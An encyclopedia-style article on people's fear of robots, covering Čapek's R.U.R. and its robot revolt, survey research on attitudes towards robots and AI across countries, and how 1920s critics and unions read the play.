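# Fear of robots: why people are afraid of machines that act for themselves and of artificial workers that rebel

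## What is a robot, and what do people fear about it?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. Fear of robots ranges from nervousness about standing beside one to the belief that robots will someday rule or replace people. Two fears recur in fiction and in what people tell researchers. One is of a machine that seems to think for itself, and the other is that artificial workers will turn on the people who use them. The second fear is as old as the word "robot", which originally meant a kind of worker.

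### From worker to machine

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word *robot* in print in 1920 with *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play in which manufactured workers rise up and kill humankind. The word came from his brother Josef, a painter. In a newspaper article of December 1933, available in English in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek recalled going to Josef with the idea for the play but no name for its artificial workers. He had thought of *laboři* but found it "a bit literal", and Josef told him to call them *roboti*.

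Josef took the word from *robota*. The Linda Hall Library translates this as "drudgery", while Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* gives the older and harsher sense, "forced labour". Bohemia abolished serfdom in 1848, so some Czechs in 1920 could have heard about it from people who had lived under it.

The robots in Čapek's play are made of flesh mixed from an organic paste, and a visitor to their factory cannot tell them from people, so the actors in the 1923 New York production wore human clothes. By 1929 another New York production had put the robots in shiny breastplates and riveted helmets. Čapek complained in print in 1935 that he had never meant to "furnish the world with plate-metal dummies studded with cogwheels", but the complaint had no effect. Engelsberg Ideas argues that the new costumes also changed the fear, turning a play about what war and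 industry do to people into a story about machines with minds of their own.

An automaton is a self-moving mechanical figure, usually built for show and before electronics. A humanoid has a roughly human body plan, while an android is meant to pass for a person. The word "android" is much older than "robot". The etymology *robot / android* traces it through French to Greek roots meaning "man" and "form", and finds it in English by 1657, in accounts of a magical figure that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus had supposedly made.

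For *The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots* (2023), Krpan, Booth and Damien collected 277 characteristics that members of the public associate with robots and had a second group sort them. The characteristics fell into five clusters. Three described how far robots resemble humans, what they consist of and what tasks they can do. The other two were good qualities and bad qualities, so the ordinary idea of a robot already includes approval and disapproval.

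### Autonomy, actual and apparent

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its actions without a person directing each one. A machine can have some autonomy and still obey. For example, a robot that chooses its own route to an address is still following the order to go there.

A factory arm that welds the same seam all day runs without anyone steering it, but it chooses nothing, because a programmer fixed its path beforehand. A delivery robot has more autonomy because it picks its own route to a destination that a person sets, and it stops when a child runs out in front of it. A humanoid robot might walk into a room, wave and answer questions while a hidden person controls it remotely. Anyone watching would think it the most autonomous of the three, but it decides as little as the welding arm does. Researchers often use this setup, called the "Wizard of Oz" method, to study how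 people respond to abilities that a robot does not have.

People respond to how autonomous they think a robot is. An online experiment in *Attitudes Toward Robots as Equipment and Coworkers* compared teleoperated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous robots. Respondents preferred teleoperated or semi-autonomous robots to fully autonomous ones as equipment, but the level of autonomy made no difference to their attitude toward robots as coworkers. Perhaps people expect a coworker, but not a tool, to act without instructions.

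Fully autonomous robots are also less common than people imagine, at least in emergency work. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 firefighters, medics and other responders in eight countries for *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*. Most felt that few of the robots in use could operate fully on their own.

People can disagree about how independent the same robot is. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had 28 students and staff at a British university share a mock living room with a robot. In one session it drove fast and straight, said "Excuse me" and pressed on. In the other it slowed down near the person, followed them with its camera and gave way with "After you". Overall, participants rated the two styles about equally, but those who already felt uneasy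 about meeting robots tended to see the polite version as more autonomous, less predictable and less considerate. This result is only suggestive, because the team ran more than a hundred correlations on 28 people, and a few that large would appear by chance.

### What people who work with robots fear

Much research on fear of robots asks people about robots they have never encountered. A Finnish team instead asked an open question of 391 employees, mostly in Britain and the United States, who had used physical robots at work, including logistics, packaging, laboratory and service robots. The team sorted the answers into nine kinds of fear, and one answer could count as several kinds.

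The last column of the table distinguishes realistic threats from identity threats, as much of the psychological research on fear of robots does. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to people's safety, jobs or resources. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what people think makes humans distinct and valuable. An accountant who loses her salary to a machine suffers the first kind of harm, while one who keeps her salary but no longer sees the value of her skill suffers the second.

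| Fear | Mentions | What employees described | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss and role changes | 165 | Lost income, shorter hours, mass unemployment | Realistic |
| Unreliability | 94 | Breakdowns, mistakes that nobody notices | Mostly neither |
| Safety | 61 | Injury, hacking, cameras and microphones at work | Realistic |
| Ethics and decisions | 45 | Bad automated decisions, inequality, managers who play down a robot's limits | Mostly neither |
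| Humanity | 44 | Less human contact, loss of team spirit | Mostly neither |
| Extra work and costs | 33 | Repairs, "babysitting the robot" | Realistic |
| Identity and self-development | 31 | Feeling obsolete, losing skills, falling behind | Identity, partly realistic |
| Robot takeover | 31 | Anything from robots filling every job to an uprising | Both |
| War and weapons | 5 | Robot armies | Realistic |

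The distinction between realistic and identity threats comes from research on how human groups regard one another. *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots and software agents by treating them as a possible outgroup. In place of identity threat, the paper uses "symbolic threat", meaning that newcomers may bring different norms and upset the social order. The two overlap but differ slightly, since a robot could leave every custom in place and still make people wonder what is special about humans.

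Three of the nine categories, unreliability, ethics and "humanity", don't fit well under either realistic threat or identity threat, and they account for 183 of the 509 mentions. Unreliability is the clearest case, because these employees worried that robots would work badly, and a robot has to work well to take someone's job or make her feel superfluous. The worry does become a realistic threat where a mistake could hurt a patient. The fears about ethics are largely about the people who program, buy and manage robots. Identity threat could be stretched to cover "humanity", because respondents thought of warmth as something only people supply, but most of them expected to miss their colleagues. Only a few minded robots that look too human.

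The takeover fears come closest to the revolt in Čapek's play, and strikingly, they came from people who had worked alongside packaging machines. Some wrote that robots would "turn against humans" or keep them as servants. But the category also includes answers about robots taking over the world of work, so it is unclear how many of the 31 mentions were about a revolt. The answers also don't show how common fear is, because employees were asked what kinds of fears they had, which invited them to think of some. Even so, 65 replied that they had none.

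### Fear, anxiety, dislike and worry

Everyday speech calls all of these reactions fear. In the stricter sense, fear is a response to something a person judges dangerous, and it comes with an urge to protect oneself, as when a worker sees a robot's arm swing and steps back. Anxiety arises before there is any definite danger. *The persuasive power of robot touch* measured participants' anxiety with the Robot Anxiety Scale, which includes the statement "I am concerned what kinds of movements the robot will make". They scored 2.48 on average for anxiety about a robot's behaviour and 3.41 for anxiety about whether it could follow a conversation. As with the Finnish employees, much of the unease was about a machine that might not do its job well enough.

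People can dislike robots without being especially nervous about them. In *Diversity Training With Robots*, participants averaged 3.39 out of 7 for robot anxiety before the training, slightly below the midpoint, but only 2.46 for liking robots.

Reasoned worry is different because it is a judgement about consequences, which a person can hold while calm. Two questionnaire statements in *Great Expectations?* illustrate the difference. People who agree with "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me" are describing a feeling they can't explain. "Robots will try to free themselves from humans" is a prediction, and a person could agree with it in any mood, even a hopeful one.

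### How questionnaires measure the reactions

The best-known instrument is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, or NARS, which Nomura and three colleagues published in 2006. According to the HRI Scale Database (2024), they built it on two older ideas: computer anxiety, and communication apprehension, the dread some people feel about talking to others. Respondents say how far they agree with 14 statements in three groups:

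- Situations and interactions with robots: "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot."
- The social influence of robots: "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots."
- Emotions in interaction with robots: "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions." Agreement here counts as a less negative attitude.

A single total therefore combines nervousness about performing in front of others with a prediction about the future of civilisation. Syrdal and colleagues tested the internal consistency of their 28 participants' answers and dropped three statements, including the one about robots dominating society. The sample is too small to settle much, but a person's views on whether robots will dominate society may be a poor guide to how she feels with a robot in the room.

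Koverola and colleagues took that separation as their starting point in 2022. Their General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale has 20 statements, which the HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) lists in full, five for each combination of personal or societal and positive or negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | "I would feel relaxed talking with a robot" | "I don't want a robot to touch me" |
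| Societal | "Robots can make life easier" | "Widespread use of robots is going to take away jobs from people" |

The two negative halves can produce very different scores. Tan and colleagues gave them to 324 twins in Beijing, aged 25 to 35. On a seven-point scale, personal unease averaged 3.07 and worry about robots' effect on society averaged 5.50. The correlation between the two was only .16, and it fell to about .03 when the team repeatedly drew one twin at random from each pair to keep siblings' similar answers from inflating it. In this group, people who worried more about society were hardly more likely to say that robots made them nervous, and they felt slightly more affinity with robots.

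The 5.50 should not be read as strong fear, because even a robotics engineer might agree with one of the societal statements, that robotics "needs to be closely monitored". The first responders whom Ruan and colleagues surveyed with the same scale were also more concerned for society than for themselves, though for all but three of the 22, hopes for society were at least as strong as worries. Neither scale includes a statement directly about rebellion. The closest statements in NARS are about robots dominating society, or something bad happening if they "developed into living beings"; the closest in the newer scale is about "societal upheavals" from unregulated use.

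### The range of reactions

Questionnaires about negative attitudes will mostly turn up negative attitudes, so Krpan and colleagues let people supply the reactions themselves. Their seven studies had 9,274 British and American participants and covered robots from 28 areas of life, including education, hospitality and industry. In one study, 330 people wrote down what they felt, thought and did when they encountered such robots, or what they imagined they would. Their answers contained more than 10,000 separate points. These included anxiety, avoidance and the sense that robots restrict freedom, dehumanise people or cause humanity to degenerate. They also included happiness and the thought that robots might help people improve themselves.

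The researchers turned these points into statements, which new participants used to rate pictures and descriptions of particular robots. In the statistical analysis, the ratings fell into three groups: positive reactions, negative reactions and judgements of competence. According to LSE's summary, *explaining our feelings about robots*, people first try to work out whether a robot can help them, whether it can harm them and whether it is any good at what it does. Positive and negative reactions were separate dimensions, so one person can score high on both. Participants rated only pictures and descriptions, and they may well react differently to a two-tonne industrial arm in motion.

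Personality explained some of the differences in people's reactions, in ways the researchers had not expected. The most robust predictor of negative reactions was psychopathy, here meaning a trait that everyone has to some degree. A dislike of other people's inventions accounted for part of this link. People more prone to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human, had both stronger positive and stronger negative reactions. Their general warmth towards objects with human features partly explained the positive link, but none of the several explanations Krpan and colleagues tested accounted for the negative one.

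## How many people are afraid of robots, and where?

How many people say they are afraid of robots depends on what pollsters ask. In 2015, about a quarter of American adults said they were afraid of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, an average of 42% of adults across nine countries said that when they thought about robots, they felt worried that something might go wrong. These figures don't show that fear has grown, because worry is milder than fear and many people now count chatbots as robots.

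### Worry in nine countries

The newer figure is an average of the results in Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026). Hexagon sells measurement and robotics technology, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The firm Vitreous World surveyed 9,000 adults and 9,000 children for Hexagon in October and November 2025. The adults said whether "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described how they felt when thinking about robots.

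| Region | Country | Adults who felt worried |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | United Kingdom | 52% |
| Europe | Germany | 44% |
| Europe | Switzerland | 39% |
| Americas | United States | 45% |
| Americas | Brazil | 45% |
| Asia | China | 44% |
| Asia | India | 42% |
| Asia | Japan | 35% |
| Asia | South Korea | 29% |

Hexagon's chief technology officer later gave a different list of countries in TechRadar's *What the UK’s robot anxiety reveals about how automation will scale*, replacing Brazil, India and Switzerland with France, Italy and Spain. The original list is probably correct, since it comes with a result for each country.

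Someone who expects a delivery robot to get stuck on a kerb could agree with the statement without being afraid. Hexagon used a stronger word in another question. In its *People want robots in warehouses and factories, not hospitals or schools* (2026), 38% of adults said that a robot colleague would be frightening, and 40% said it would be exciting. Krpan, Booth and Damien's studies suggested that people can feel both. In China, 44% of adults were worried about robots and 81% were excited about their potential, so at least a quarter were both.

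Vitreous World also asked what worried people most about the growing use of robots at work. Hacking or misuse came first, at 51%, followed by malfunction or physical harm and job replacement, at 41% each. In a July 2026 survey of Americans by Breakwater Strategy and YouGov, most expected robots to take other people's jobs rather than their own, according to Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*. Hexagon concludes that machines "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but its release gives no figure for that fear, so it could be common or rare. People who fear hacking are afraid of whoever might take control of the robot, rather than of the robot rebelling.

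### Fear of AI in 20 countries

Countries rank differently when people are asked about AI doing particular jobs. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. The study is about AI in general, but participants first watched a one-minute video about AI, which included self-driving cars, and had to answer correctly that AI can be part of a physical machine such as a robot.

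On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear of AI in these occupations was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, all above 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, all below 53. The United States is also near the top for worry in the Hexagon survey, and Japan is again near the bottom. China was among the least afraid of AI but slightly above average for worry, while India was among the most afraid but only average for worry. A person who thinks a warehouse robot might break down could still be happy with an AI doctor.

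Of the occupations studied, people feared AI judges most or second most in all 20 countries, and AI journalists least or second least in 17. Most participants also overestimated how afraid other people in their country were.

Dong and colleagues tested whether national characteristics, including wealth, the rule of law, religiosity, individualism and investment in AI, could explain the differences. None correlated significantly with fear for any of the six occupations, although a weak link would be easy to miss with only 20 countries.

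International comparisons of attitudes to robots specifically are harder to find. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only 14 dealt with robotics, and about a tenth of the 251 compared countries.

### Has fear grown?

In the Hexagon survey, 56% of British adults and 76% of Chinese adults said they considered AI chatbots to be robots. Hexagon defined a robot as a machine that can carry out tasks by itself or with human guidance, and gave as examples machines that build products, deliver goods or help at home. The company points out that 61% of British adults had used AI in the previous three months, and suggests that AI in physical form makes them anxious. But given how many British adults consider chatbots to be robots, some may have been thinking of chatbots when they said that robots worried them.

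Surveys about fear of robots are hard to compare over time because the word "robot" can bring different machines to mind. Someone polled in 2012 might have pictured a factory arm or a film character, while someone polled today might picture the chatbot on her phone. Pollsters could repeat a question word for word and find more fear only because people were picturing a different machine.

In May 2015, a nationally representative sample of 1,541 American adults told the Chapman Survey of American Fears how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions and act on them, robots replacing people in the workforce, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Those who feared one tended to fear the others about as much, so Liang and Lee combined the four answers into one score in a 2017 analysis. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The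 largest group, 44%, was not afraid, and another 30% were slightly afraid. The remaining 26% were afraid or very afraid, but some of them may have been thinking mainly of their jobs.

According to Dong and colleagues, Liang and Lee found that people with lower incomes and less education are more afraid of robots and AI. Women and older people were also slightly more afraid. Sex, age, education, income and employment together explained less than 3% of the differences in fear between people, and how much science fiction they watched explained another 0.4%. Other fears were better predictors. People who feared drones were more likely to fear robots and AI (a correlation of .36), as were those who feared loneliness (.25) or unemployment (.23).

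The best evidence on changes over time comes from the European Union's Eurobarometer polls, which asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. In all three years, interviewers first described a robot as a machine that can help people without constant guidance, for example on a factory floor, as a cleaner or in search and rescue. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. The table gives the averages on scales from 0 to 9, where a higher number means a more favourable view or greater comfort.

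| Question | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Robots as helpers and companions for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Europeans became less favourable towards robots, mainly robots at work, and mostly after 2014. They became slightly more comfortable with robot surgery and driverless cars, though their comfort with these had started much lower. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news reports about robots replacing workers may have caused the drop, but they had no data on what respondents read or watched. The questions measured approval and comfort, not fear.

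Men, white-collar workers and people with more education had more favourable views of robots, while age made almost no difference. *Fear of robots at work* (2017) analysed the 2012 poll's answers from 11,206 members of the labour force in 20 European countries and found more fear among people whose jobs or incomes robots were more likely to harm.

Nationality was a poor predictor of a person's general view of robots. Danes averaged 6.8 out of 9 in 2017 and Greeks 5.0, but only about 5% of the variation in answers was between countries rather than within them.

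### Does contact with robots reduce fear?

Hexagon argues that people are most anxious where they rarely see robots. Its main example is the UK, where adults were the least likely to have seen or used a robot in real life (30%) and the most likely to worry. China doesn't fit this pattern, because its adults were the most likely to have seen or used one (75%), yet 44% were worried, slightly more than the average of 42%. In South Korea, where 50% had seen or used one according to TechRadar, only 29% were worried. The figures for comfort fit the argument better than those for worry, since 63% of Chinese adults would be comfortable with a robot in the home, compared with 32% in the UK.

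But even a perfect match across all nine countries would not show how meeting a robot affects a person. Countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers print about robots and what happens to workers whom robots replace. Attitudes could also affect how many robots people meet, because a restaurant owner is more likely to buy a robot waiter if her customers already like the idea. And national averages don't show which individuals are worried. Hexagon's figures could be the same even if every Briton who had met a robot were among the 52% who felt worried.

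In the 20-country study, Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job requires, such as fairness in a judge. They counted how many of eight traits each participant thought AI could supply to the required degree. Among individuals, this count explained 0.4% of the variation in fear. When the team averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, the count explained 40% of the variation, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. Anyone who saw only these averages would greatly overestimate how well the count predicts a particular person's fear.

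Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that in the 2014 Eurobarometer, people with more personal experience of robots had more favourable views of them. Contact may have reassured them, but people who like robots are also more likely to buy a robot vacuum cleaner or take a job that involves robots. Between 2012 and 2014, personal experience of robots became more common, yet the share of Europeans with a positive view of them fell from 70% to 64%. If contact did make people more favourable, something else must have outweighed its effect.

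Gnambs and Appel describe two theories that make opposite predictions. The first is that robots disturb people partly because they are new and hard to classify, so familiarity should reduce the fear. The second is that people focus on the benefits of robots while the technology is far off, but give more weight to the dangers as it gets closer. Someone might like the idea of a driverless taxi, for example, but become wary when one pulls up outside their house. Europe's falling approval fits the second theory better, but it doesn't rule out the first, because each poll questioned different people and so could not track how anyone's views changed after meeting a robot.

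An experiment could test this by choosing at random who meets a robot and comparing their fear with that of people who did not. A large public demonstration in Osaka in September 2024 came close to choosing at random who met a robot. For *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars*, El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from 2,285 visitors to the event, Avatar Land, where people could try out robots and virtual agents. Of these visitors, 333 had been to a mock home where three robots worked together to fetch an object that someone in bed pointed at. No one steered the robots, but the team had prepared the instructions and the division of tasks in advance to make sure the demonstration worked.

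Afterwards, 74.7% of the 333 said they were very likely to use such robots in daily life or would do so under the right conditions. Eight people, or 2.4%, did not want to use them. These are good results for robots that act without a human operator, but they are weak evidence on whether contact reduces fear. The respondents chose to visit and to fill in the form, and the researchers estimate that around ten times as many visitors did not fill it in. The team did not ask about attitudes beforehand, had no comparison group, and asked about using the robots rather than being afraid of them. El Hafi and colleagues report that reliability was the main concern, but the evidence is largely that three of the eight people who declined said they could not use the robots well.

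The type of robot probably matters too. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, has noticed that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". Meeting one may not reduce the fear of someone who has to work beside an industrial arm.

### Does Japan love robots?

Many people believe that the Japanese love robots and that Westerners fear them. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, review the usual explanations, several of which are religious. Shinto, Japan's original religion, derives from animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. People who accept that a stone has a spirit should easily accept that a robot has one. Buddhism teaches that nothing has a permanent self, which makes people and machines less distinct. Judaism, Christianity and Islam, by contrast, forbid idols, and in Genesis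 God creates man in his own image, so an engineer who builds a humanlike machine might seem to be taking over God's role. Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese robotics pioneer, saw no such offence and wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are its grandchildren.

Other explanations involve popular culture and work. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, the heroic robot in the comics Osamu Tezuka began in 1951, while Western audiences had *R.U.R.* and later *The Terminator*. Japanese companies that brought in robots also tended to retrain workers for other jobs, whereas American companies more often laid workers off.

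These explanations have weaknesses. MacDorman and colleagues acknowledge that few Japanese people today believe literally in Shinto or Buddhism, though they think both religions had a lasting influence on attitudes to technology. The scientist who builds Astro Boy to replace his son then rejects him, so that story is not simply a happy one. More basically, researchers who compared Japan with other countries often did not find the difference in attitudes that these explanations are meant to explain.

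In a 2005 study, Bartneck and colleagues gave the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale to Chinese, Dutch and Japanese participants. The Japanese were the most concerned about robots' influence on society, according to MacDorman and colleagues. In 2007 Bartneck's team added Americans, Germans and Mexicans. Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese worried about robots' effect on society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese people see more robots, especially in the media, and may therefore know more about their shortcomings. Hexagon would predict the opposite effect. However, the participants were recruited from special-interest groups, such as online robot forums, and may not be typical of their countries.

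MacDorman and colleagues compared the faculty of a Japanese university with the faculty of an American one. They worried that Japanese participants might repeat the common view of their country as robot-friendly, so they used an implicit association test as well as a questionnaire. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. If people sort faster when robots share a category with weapons than when humans do, researchers infer that they associate robots more strongly with weapons. The Japanese faculty had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots. On the questionnaire, however, the Americans rated people as more threatening than robots. University staff don't represent the general population of either country, but the results provide no evidence that greater experience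 had made the Japanese group warmer towards robots.

The newer surveys give some support to the popular belief. Japan had the second-lowest share of worried adults in the Hexagon survey and was among the three least fearful countries in the study by Dong and colleagues. Some of this may come from how people in different countries use rating scales, and people who worry less about robots don't necessarily love them. The results also don't fit the religious explanation well. South Koreans, who have no Shinto tradition, were less worried than the Japanese. Turkey and Saudi Arabia are both mostly Muslim, but Turkey was among the least fearful of the 20 countries and Saudi Arabia was among the most fearful.

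## Why did the first stage robots rebel, and how did audiences explain it?

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, robots kill everyone on earth except one builder, and the characters disagree about why. Reviewers in the 1920s also disagreed, but many treated the robots as stand-ins for factory workers. These reviewers feared, or in some cases welcomed, a revolution by human workers. By the 1930s, people usually pictured robots as metal machines, and unions used them as a symbol of lost jobs.

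### How the revolt comes about

The Czech National Theatre in Prague planned to stage Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* first but had to postpone. Amateurs in the town of Hradec Králové performed it anyway on 2 January 1921, and the National Theatre fined them, according to Engelsberg Ideas. The play opened in Prague later that month and in New York in October 1922. Most Americans who read it read the 1923 English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair.

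The story takes place on an island where a company makes robots. Old Rossum, the scientist who discovered the process, wanted to make a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted a cheap worker, so he left out everything that work did not require, including the ability to feel happy or play the piano. Each robot costs $150 with its clothes, does the work of two and a half men and lasts at most about twenty years. Alquist, the head of construction, points out that robots will put all the world's workers out of a job. Harry Domin, the general manager, agrees, but expects goods to become so cheap that nobody will need a job.

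Helena Glory comes to the island to free the robots on behalf of the Humanity League, and finds that they don't want anything. They would have no use for wages, because nothing pleases them. Now and then, though, a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers consider this "Robot's Cramp" a mechanical fault and destroy the robot in a stamping mill, but Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul.

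Robots also injure themselves, since they feel almost no pain and will put a hand into a moving machine. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, is therefore developing pain nerves "for industrial reasons". The labour historian Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, describes the cramp as an unintended result of adding these nerves. In the 1923 text, however, robots already suffer from the cramp while Gall is still working on the nerves, so they first refuse to work before they have them.

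The remaining acts take place ten years later, when Helena is married to Domin. Workers in America have smashed robots, and people have given the robots guns to use against the workers. Before any robots rebelled, governments had bought them as soldiers and were using them to kill people. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, and Helena assumes that a commander ordered it.

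At Helena's request, Gall has secretly made a few hundred robots more like humans, mainly by increasing what he calls their "irritability". Helena put one of them, Radius, in the library, where he could read everything, because she wanted him to prove that robots were people's equals. Instead he smashes statues and refuses to work. He tells her that he doesn't want a master, and when she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people." The rules require the company to destroy him, but Helena saves him.

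By then robots elsewhere are already in revolt. They have formed an organisation in the French port of Le Havre and seized weapons, railways and ships. When the mail boat arrives at the island on time, the managers conclude that the revolt has failed. To prevent another, Domin announces that every country will have its own factory making "National Robots" of a different colour and language. People will encourage these robots to hate one another so that they can never unite again.

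The boat turns out to be carrying only leaflets, with orders for robots everywhere to kill all human beings, spare the factories and go back to work. The managers hope to trade the secret formula for their lives, but Helena has burned it because she wanted the factory to close. The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist. Radius spares him because he works with his hands, as robots do.

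### The explanations in the play

While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about who is to blame. Their arguments and the robots' later statements to Alquist contain at least five explanations of the revolt. Each has some support in the plot but is incomplete.

| Explanation | Support in the play | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Gall gives robots pain, and some robots later credit pain and horror with giving them a soul | Robot's Cramp came first |
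| Education | Radius spends his time in a library before he rebels | Missionaries and anarchists had lectured robots for years without any effect |
| A soul | Radius sweats with fear, and his heart flutters like a human one | Gall altered only about one robot in a million |
| Imitation of people | People used robots as soldiers, and Radius tells Alquist to "read history" | Two other robots become human by falling in love |
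| Profit and numbers | Manufacturers and armies kept ordering robots until they vastly outnumbered people | Superior numbers explain why the robots won, not why they wanted to fight |

When Gall confesses to having changed some of the robots, Busman, the business manager, works out that only one in a million was changed and decides that so few cannot matter. According to a synopsis printed with the 1923 text, however, a few hundred were enough to supply the ringleaders. No character in Čapek's play settles the point. Alquist blames everyone, himself included, for pursuing profit and progress, while the psychologist Hallemeier blames only the robots.

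The robots don't agree on the reason either. In the last act, Alquist asks them why they destroyed humankind, and in a fuller English translation, Čapek's *R.U.R*, several of them answer. One says they wanted to become people. Radius says they wanted to live and were more capable. Another says people gave them weapons, and another says they had seen people's mistakes. Damon, a robot leader, adds that anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and dominate.

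Selver cut Damon from the 1923 version and gave some of his lines to Radius, as Kinyon (1999) points out in *The Phenomenology of Robots*. Readers of that version therefore met one rebel leader instead of Čapek's two. In Kinyon's reading, Radius wants personal prestige, whereas Damon is willing to die for other robots and lets Alquist cut him open in search of the lost formula. She applies the philosopher Hegel's argument that a master needs someone to recognise him as one. In her interpretation, Radius destroys his chance of becoming a master by killing the people he wanted to rule. Kinyon does not think Čapek resolved the play's philosophical questions, and she notes that he was unsure about the ending.

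Čapek's comments outside the play also support more than one reading. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him telling a London magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", which sounds like a warning about technology. But after George Bernard Shaw and others discussed the play in public in London, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Higbie cites a letter to the actress Čapek later married, in which he explained why he had abandoned an earlier ending where the robots simply win. He had made fun of the managers, but he had also become anxious that someone might lead "the ignorant mass man" as easily as he had led his robots.

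### Critics and unions

The New York production ran for more than 180 performances, when the *New York Times* considered a run of 100 a likely commercial success. Higbie collected reviews, letters and articles about the play from the general press and labour journals. He found that mainstream reviewers tended to side with the humans, while labour writers usually identified with the robots to some degree. Both groups were writing a few years after the Russian Revolution, and during or soon after a worldwide wave of strikes.

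John Corbin, who reviewed the play for the *New York Times*, heard "the Russian experiment" in the rebels' language. He argued that the enemy of civilisation was "the mechanized human being" rather than the machine. Factory work, he thought, had left such people with little intelligence or sympathy. Corbin thought the play gave concrete form to the ideas of Lothrop Stoddard, whose 1922 bestseller attributed revolutions to inferior people's hatred of their betters. Stoddard also blamed charity and social welfare for keeping such people alive.

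Robert Allerton Parker, in the *Independent*, saw the robots as a growing working class that might overwhelm "the finer values of civilization" by numbers alone. He complained that Čapek had made them unable to reproduce, because he thought the real danger was how fast such a class multiplied. William Perlman, a Brooklyn reader of the *Times*, attributed the rebellion to education. Employers told workers not to think, he wrote, while reformers built them libraries and gave them a taste for better things. He believed that a little learning had led Russian workers to rebel, and that they were starving because they had not learned enough.

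Rosa Knuuti reviewed the play for the journal of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. She recognised in it the employers' wish for a standardised worker with no desires that might reduce profits, and she took the "people" the robots killed to mean the ruling class. The Electrical Workers' journal was just as cheerful about the killing. It admired the robots' "gift for revolt" and summed up the plot as a successful union campaign that ended with robots running the world for robots. The magazine *Labor Age* recommended the play as a warning to capitalism, but thought Čapek had a weak answer to how workers should rule once they had won.

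Victor Olander, a leader of the Illinois State Federation of Labor, had more mixed feelings. In speeches of the late 1920s he compared the secret formula to the trade knowledge that managers were taking from workers and keeping for themselves. He also pointed out that a human worker takes years to raise and train, and accused employers of paying too little to cover the cost. Yet he used the phrase "a sort of robot growing up in our industrial life" for the "great hordes" of unskilled workers who moved restlessly from factory to factory. The phrase could have come from Parker, but Olander's remedy was different. He wanted unions to stop ignoring these workers and recruit them.

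Corbin, Parker, Knuuti and Olander all assumed that the robots represented human workers, and disagreed mainly about who was to blame for the revolt. Much of the earliest recorded fear of robots in America was therefore a fear of other people, and none of the four worried chiefly that a machine might come to life.

### From flesh to metal

At first, theatres made the robots look like workers. In New York and Chicago they had angular haircuts and identical black trousers and grey tops, while the managers wore business suits. The poster for the New York production showed clenched fists in front of a modern city. In London in 1923, at least one robot wore a one-piece suit that suggested metal but wasn't clearly mechanical. The robots in the 1929 New York production looked more clearly mechanical, with riveted helmets, and those in the BBC's 1938 television production wore angular metal helmets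 and shoulder pads.

Meanwhile, companies and showmen were building robots of their own:

- **Televox (1927).** Westinghouse, the electrical company, developed a switching device that people could operate from a distance by voice. The *New York Times* called it an "Electrical Man". *Labor Age* joked that such workers would be "a docile lot", so employers could do without labour spies.
- **Eric Robot (1929).** A British showman brought this human-sized figure to New York. It looked like a suit of armour, had the letters "R.U.R." across its chest, and could stand, sit and answer questions.
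- **Elektro (1939).** Westinghouse showed this talking, smoking figure at the New York World's Fair. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robots before Computers*, it ran on relays, which are electrically operated switches. It responded to the rhythm of spoken commands, and its jokes came from records.

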